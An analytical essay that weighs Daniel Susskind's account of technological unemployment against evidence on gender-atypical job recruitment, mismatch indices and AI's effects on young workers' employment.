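In *How Psychological Barriers Constrain Men's Interest in Gender-Atypical Jobs*, Suh, Apfelbaum and Norton (2025) argue that men are more sensitive than women to the status that a job gains or loses from its association with one sex. In one experiment, 824 unemployed Americans who were looking for work filled in a career survey and received invented results, which matched some of them with work that people see as very masculine and others with work that people see as very feminine. Everyone read that the pay and other conditions were about average.

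On a seven-point scale, men's interest averaged 5.77 for the masculine work and 5.34 for the feminine work. Women's interest did not differ reliably between the two. The stated conditions were the same, so pay does not explain the gap among men. But 5.34 is still well above the middle of the scale, so the typical man was slightly less interested in the feminine work and far from refusing it. The participants were also about 25 on average, too young to have spent decades in a factory.

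### A recruitment experiment in social work

Susskind doubts that men who avoid these jobs because of identity can be won over by showing them that other men already do the work. Recruiters have tried this in nursing, with an advertisement from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) and an American campaign that asked, "Are you man enough to be a nurse?" Susskind quotes a study of men in pink-collar jobs that found no effect from changing how many men they believed were in the job.

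In *Breaking Gender Barriers* (2021), Alexia Delfino, an economist at Bocconi University in Milan, worked with a large British recruiter of social workers during its 2017 campaign. The recruiter offered graduates and final-year students two years of paid on-the-job training and did not require experience in social work. Her sample was 5,417 people, including 1,013 men, who had registered an interest and met the entry requirements.

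Each of them received an email inviting them to apply, in which Delfino randomly varied two details. One was a photograph of a real social worker, either a man or a woman. The other was the share of past trainees who had earned one of the two top grades for their dealings with families, given as either 66% or 89%. Both figures came from the recruiter's records. A separate group received the usual email, with neither a photograph nor a figure.

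The photograph tested the role of gender identity. Men who saw a male social worker were 1.7 percentage points *less* likely to apply than men who saw a woman, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The figure for trainees' grades had more effect. About 52% of men who read that 89% of trainees had earned top grades applied, and the rate was 7 percentage points higher among men who read 66%. Delfino estimates that an 11% rise in pay would have had a similar effect on a typical candidate. The lower figure's advantage over the recruiter's usual email is less certain, because it was only 4.9 points and could be due to chance.

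The lower figure also seems to have attracted better candidates. About 16% of the men who applied after reading it received an offer, compared with 10% of those who read the higher one. Among the men who took the job, those who had read the lower figure scored higher in assessments over the next two years, but only 43 men were hired in all, too few to support a firm conclusion.

The men in Delfino's study seem to have taken the lower figure to mean that ability counts for more in the job. If nearly everyone earns a top grade, a talented person has little chance to stand out. Susskind says the study shows that men respond when told the work is hard, which isn't quite what Delfino found. *Bridging the gender gap*, her later summary (Delfino, 2024), reports that her surveys did not support the idea that men had taken the figure to mean harder daily tasks.

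Susskind also describes the failed message as telling men that lots of men do these jobs. The emails contained only one photograph and no such statement. In Delfino's separate surveys, people who had seen a woman's picture expected about 74% of applicants to be women, compared with 68% among those who had seen a man's. A shift of about six points is a weak test of whether men care about working mostly with women. Few men changed their minds about whether the job was desirable for a man.

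The sample also limits the result, because these men had already registered for a job in social work, which excluded any man who found the idea unthinkable. Delfino argues that men outside her sample might react more strongly to both messages. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that a former steelworker would react like a graduate already considering the job.

The experiment is therefore odd support for Susskind's argument. It tested identity against doubts about success, and only the message about success changed what men did. One reading is that identity matters less than Susskind thinks, at least among men willing to consider the work. Irmert prefers another reading, that norms about men's work are too strong for a photograph to change.

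The social work results are a reason for caution about the nursing campaigns. The NHS advertisement relied mainly on showing men at work, the approach that failed in social work, although a film may be more persuasive than a picture in an email. The American slogan challenges men to prove their masculinity, and it doesn't show them that the job rewards talent either. Susskind reports no figures on whether either campaign recruited more men.

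If men avoid these jobs partly because of their status, as Suh and colleagues argue, an employer could stress the respect the work deserves, which may be a more effective message. In *Masculinity Over Money?*, a release from INFORMS, which published their paper, Apfelbaum says that failing to address these psychological barriers would miss a huge opportunity to strengthen critical industries. An employer would still want to see whether applications rose before relying on this message. Messages aimed at men may also put women off. In Delfino's experiment, women were about 7.5% less likely to apply when the email showed a man.

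### Unemployment or choice

Economists usually call unemployment voluntary when a person could have a job at the going wage and declines it. By that standard, everyone with a true identity mismatch is voluntarily unemployed, since identity mismatch by definition involves an open job that they could do. Official statistics still count a man who turns down care work as unemployed while he looks for factory work, whatever his reason for refusing.

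The case for calling these refusals a choice is stronger than Susskind allows. Other people with the same skills and bills to pay take the jobs that these people refuse, and parents or taxpayers have to support those who wait. Susskind accepts part of this. He told Carlsson-Szlezak that social solidarity depends on a feeling that everyone is pulling their weight, and that society expects people who can work to look for a job or retrain. He used the point to argue against paying everyone an unconditional basic income.

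Susskind replies that from these people's point of view they are out of work, "and that is what matters". This reply is inadequate, because the same is true of someone who retires early to play golf. A better reply starts with Oh's labourers, who turned down ten days' pay for ten minutes' work, even in private. That is hard to dismiss as laziness or a bargaining tactic. They did not choose the caste rules that made the task unbearable, just as a machinist did not choose the ideas about manhood he grew up with, or to lose the job that suited those ideas. Although he chooses to refuse the next job, his options are worse than they were before automation.

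That reply fits the machinist much better than the graduates. Technology took away work that he had and found acceptable, so it is partly the cause of his idleness even if he could end it tomorrow. A graduate who waits for a government post has not lost work to a machine. If the post is valuable enough, waiting may well be a good gamble, and calling it technological unemployment would stretch the term to cover almost anyone who holds out for a better job.

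## Telling work out of reach from a shortage of work

Mismatches of skill, place and identity are Susskind's main worry only while technology keeps creating enough work for everyone. In an April 2026 Gresham lecture, he argued that this may not last, because task encroachment strengthens the substituting force and weakens the complementing force.

### How the demand for people could weaken

Susskind divides the complementing force into the productivity effect, the bigger-pie effect and the changing-pie effect. In the productivity effect, machines make people better at the tasks they still perform. This helps workers only while a person can do the task more cheaply than a machine alone.

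Susskind illustrates the limit with chess. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. He later took comfort in what he called centaur chess, in which a person and a machine play as a team. In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a tournament open to any combination of people and computers, and mixed teams beat even the strongest machines. In 2017 Google's AlphaZero, given only the rules and a day of training against itself, beat the best existing chess program in a 100-game match without losing a game. The economist Tyler Cowen has said that the human now adds "absolutely nothing" to such a team.

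AlphaZero played another program, not a mixed team, so the match alone does not prove Cowen right. Chess also has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, unlike nursing or building. But the example shows that a successful partnership between people and machines may be only a stage before machines work alone.

The bigger-pie effect is the extra spending that comes with higher incomes. Britain's economy grew 113-fold between 1700 and 2000, but whether growth creates jobs depends on how many people it takes to produce the extra output. Employment in an industry equals its output divided by output per worker, so employment falls whenever output per worker grows faster than output.

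British farms now produce about five times as much as in 1860, but Susskind reports in a 2021 chapter that their workforce has fallen from 3.2 million to 380,000. Output per worker has therefore risen roughly 42-fold. Manufacturing produces about 150% more than in 1948 with 40% of the workers, a sixfold rise in output per worker. Neither decline left Britain short of work, because other industries took people on. The figures show only that an industry can grow while it sheds workers. Susskind fears the same could happen to the whole economy.

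Those other industries grew through the changing-pie effect, as people spent their rising incomes on new things. Nobody in the 1780s could have foreseen that a National Health Service would employ more people than there were men then working on Britain's farms. Susskind suspects that newer industries need fewer people. AT&T, the most valuable American company in 1964, had 758,611 employees, while Apple, the most valuable in 2018, had about 132,000. Industries that appeared in the first decade of this century accounted for only about 0.5% of American employment.

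This evidence is weaker than the farm figures. Apple pays other firms to assemble its phones, so its own payroll understates the work it creates. New kinds of job also appear in old industries, as when a hospital hires data analysts.

All three effects depend on what Susskind calls the superiority assumption, that people will be better placed than machines to do whatever tasks growth requires. He argues that even if customers keep preferring people for some tasks, no economic law guarantees enough demand for those tasks to give everyone a well-paid job. He thinks it would be serious if even 15% to 20% of people went without one.

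There is some evidence that the substituting force can outweigh the complementing force. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo studied industrial robots in the United States from 1990 to 2007 and found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. Firms buy industrial robots largely to replace people, though, so other technologies may do less harm.

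### New tasks, and what happened to horses

Acemoglu and Restrepo also supply the main reply to Susskind. In their model, automation makes displaced workers cheaper to hire, which gives firms a reason to invent new and more complex tasks for them. They argue that people therefore need not lose their work as horses did, since horses could do little except pull loads.

Susskind asks why nobody invented new tasks for horses when they became cheap. He answers that machines had by then overtaken horses at everything useful they could do, and that the same may happen to people in more and more activities. The expectation that new tasks will be invented for cheap workers therefore assumes that people will remain better than machines at some useful tasks. The comparison with horses doesn't show that this assumption will fail, and people can learn a far wider range of tasks than horses can.

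In the 2020 interview, Carlsson-Szlezak raised another objection, that the owners of the machines must spend or invest their income somewhere, so some of it should end up as demand for workers. Susskind agreed that some demand would remain but doubted it would be enough to employ everyone who wants a job.

Susskind has never put a date on the shortage of work. He told Carver in 2020 that friction was the challenge of the 2020s, and in *Work, Out of Reach* he expected it to dominate for another five to ten years, which runs into the 2030s. In his written summary of the April lecture, he describes the later shift to a shortage as possible but not inevitable. He also reports that the leaders of the large technology companies expect to build AI that outperforms people at every economically useful task within five to ten years. If they are right, the shortage could begin about when he expects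 friction to stop being the main problem.

### Measuring mismatch

Economists have a way to estimate how much unemployment comes from people looking for work in the wrong places or occupations. Şahin, Song and colleagues (2013), in *Mismatch Unemployment*, divide the economy into separate job markets and calculate

*M* = 1 − Σ (*v*ᵢ/*v*)^*α* (*u*ᵢ/*u*)^(1−*α*).

Here *v*ᵢ is the number of vacancies in market *i*, *u*ᵢ is the number of unemployed people looking for work there, and *v* and *u* are the totals for the whole economy. Σ means adding up the results for all markets. *α*, set at 0.5, measures how strongly hiring responds to extra vacancies as opposed to extra job seekers. *M* is the share of possible hires that the economy loses because job seekers are in the wrong markets, compared with an economy where an imaginary planner can move them at no cost.

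Suppose there are 100 job seekers and 100 vacancies. Factory work has 80 of the job seekers and 20 of the vacancies, while care work has 20 of the job seekers and 80 of the vacancies. Each market contributes √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4, so *M* is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the economy loses one possible hire in five. If 60 people moved from factory work to care work, *M* would fall to zero.

If half the vacancies in each market disappear, leaving 10 and 40, *M* is still 0.2 because the shares have not changed, even though there are now two people for every vacancy. The index measures friction, so it does not show whether there is a general shortage of work. It would be zero in an economy with 100 job seekers and 10 vacancies if both were spread across the markets in the same proportions.

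Şahin and colleagues applied the index to the American recession that followed the financial crisis. Unemployment rose by 5.4 percentage points between 2006 and October 2009. Mismatch between narrowly defined occupations explained up to 29% of the rise, and mismatch between broad occupations explained 21%. When they allowed for differences in productivity and ease of hiring, the shares fell to 17% and 11%. Mismatch between counties explained less than 3%, which fits the earlier finding that moving job seekers to better places would raise hiring only slightly.

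Occupational mismatch affected educated people too. It explained about 24% of the rise in unemployment among college graduates, compared with 12% among people who had not finished high school. Unemployment rose much less among graduates overall, but their specialised training may have made it harder for them to change occupation.

These estimates are in one sense upper limits, because real people cannot change occupation freely. But they also miss mismatch within an occupation, which makes them too low. For example, they treat an unemployed web developer with outdated skills as a good match for a nearby web developer vacancy. Including discouraged workers hardly changed the results.

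If technology were steadily widening the mismatches, the index should rise over time, but later estimates show no common trend:

- In the United States, Birinci, Mercan and See (2024), in *Mismatch Unemployment During COVID-19 and the Post-Pandemic Labor Shortages*, found that mismatch between industries and between occupations rose in the pandemic but stayed below its level after the financial crisis. Mismatch between states remained small.
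- Pizzinelli and Shibata (2022), in *Has COVID-19 Induced Labor Market Mismatch?*, found that it rose sharply in both the United States and Britain and returned to earlier levels within a few quarters.
- In Germany, Bauer and Weber (2026), in *Decomposing Variations in Labor Market Mismatch*, found a downward trend from 2007 to 2023. Mismatch there fell at the start of recessions, the opposite of the American pattern.
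- In Quebec, CIRANO (2026), a research centre, found a significant increase between 2016 and 2024, with the index averaging 0.086.

Index levels are not comparable between studies, because the index rises when researchers divide the economy into more markets. The direction of change is more informative, and it gives little support to the idea that the mismatches are widening everywhere. It does not refute Susskind either, because the index leaves out most people who have withdrawn from work.

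### When low pay or missing vacancies mislead

Even good vacancy figures may not reveal which problem an economy has, because a surplus of workers may lead to low pay instead of too few jobs. Suppose that software takes over most bookkeeping, pay for the remaining jobs drops from $25 an hour to $12, and 40 former bookkeepers refuse the 40 jobs that are open. The 100-worker test counts all 40 as frictional, but they are refusing because demand for their work has fallen. Susskind accepts that weak demand can make jobs worse as well as scarcer.

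Changes in pay help to distinguish work that is out of reach from a shortage of work. Employers who cannot find suitable people should offer more, while those with too many applicants can offer less. Birinci and colleagues found that after the pandemic, labour costs rose faster in sectors where job seekers were scarcer, as one would expect from friction. It would be useful to check pay in the same way for the poorly paid jobs that Korean graduates turn down. If it has been falling behind pay elsewhere, their refusal may have more to do with weak demand for labour than with identity.

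Employers' complaints about skill shortages are a less reliable guide. According to Coraggio, Langella and colleagues (2025), in *Mismatch in the 21st Century*, these shortages appear common when researchers ask people about them but less common in vacancy data. A firm may report a skill shortage when nobody wants the job at the wage it offers.

The other difficulty is that skill mismatch can itself reduce vacancies. In his doctoral thesis, *Technology and labor markets* (2016), Acemoglu's co-author Pascual Restrepo Mesa modelled an economy in which technology creates jobs that require new skills. Few workers have those skills yet, so recruitment is expensive and firms create fewer of the new jobs. In a summary for Marginal Revolution's *Skill mismatch unemployment is real and significant* (2015), Restrepo adds that unemployment then rises even among workers who already have the skills, and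 that the lack of jobs discourages others from learning them.

Suppose there are 100 displaced workers, and firms would create 100 jobs if they could fill them. Only 60 of the workers have the skills, so firms advertise 70 jobs and fill 60, leaving 40 people out of work and 10 vacancies. All of this unemployment began as friction, because firms would create the other 30 jobs if the 40 workers learned the skills. A simple count of vacancies would classify only 10 of the 40 as frictionally unemployed and the other 30 as structurally unemployed.

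Restrepo Mesa found that American areas more exposed to the decline of routine office work fared worse in the recession after 2007. That fits the model, though it does not show how many of the lost jobs better training would have restored. Şahin and colleagues studied a related effect, in which firms advertise too many jobs in declining occupations because applicants are plentiful there. This effect added at most half a percentage point to mismatch's share of the rise in unemployment.

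### What the evidence on AI fits

Vacancies, pay and the later careers of displaced workers are more informative together than any one of them alone.

| Evidence | Work out of reach | Shortage of work | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacancies | Many stay unfilled | Too few, even in good years | Few in a recession, more in the recovery |
| Pay in the open jobs | Rises as employers compete | Stalls or falls | Follows the business cycle |
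| Displaced workers who retrain or move | Fill jobs that would have stayed empty | Mostly take jobs that others would have had | Find work when spending recovers |

A fall in one occupation may also mean neither problem, if the people who leave it soon find similar work elsewhere.

The best-known evidence on AI concerns young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. In August 2025 they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed occupations. They revised the figure to 16% in November. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew, and pay changed little.

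This looks like the substituting force reducing junior jobs, but it doesn't show which kind of unemployment follows, or whether any does. Some of the young people may have found other work, which a count of jobs by age and occupation would not show. Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for shocks that hit whole firms, but firms may also have hired fewer junior programmers for some other reason, which could explain part of the fall.

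The wider American labour market showed much less change. The Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that it had found no clear disruption since the release of ChatGPT almost three years earlier. The two findings are compatible, because young people in highly exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. They are evidence against a general shortage of work at that time, but they are too old to show the effects of newer AI systems.

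Murnane reports that some occupations are shrinking while others are growing. This pattern comes closest to the friction Susskind describes, but it would be stronger evidence if employers in the growing occupations were also raising pay and still failing to fill posts.

### Training or a basic income

The remedy depends on why people are out of work. Education addresses the skills mismatch, but it does not move jobs to a declining town or make a man willing to take work he thinks is for women. If there are too few jobs, education mainly changes who gets them.

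If there is too little work, Susskind wants the state to take over part of the labour market's role in sharing out income. He told Carlsson-Szlezak that a basic income, a regular payment to people whether or not they have a job, addresses the structural problem, not the frictional one. He objects to making the payment unconditional and would require recipients to contribute to society in some way outside paid work. As a model, he pointed to the 15 million people in Britain who volunteer regularly. The economist Andy Haldane valued their work at about £50 billion a year.

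Carlsson-Szlezak objected that volunteers choose what to do, whereas people on a conditional income would have to do what their community asked. Susskind accepted that society would claim part of their time and leave them the rest. Someone would still have to decide which activities count, and a person who cares for a sick parent might fare very differently depending on the rules.

Restrepo's model is a reason not to give up on training too early, because a lack of vacancies may partly reflect a lack of skills. But if employers still offer only 60 jobs after all 100 workers have learned the skills, 40 people will need an income from somewhere else.
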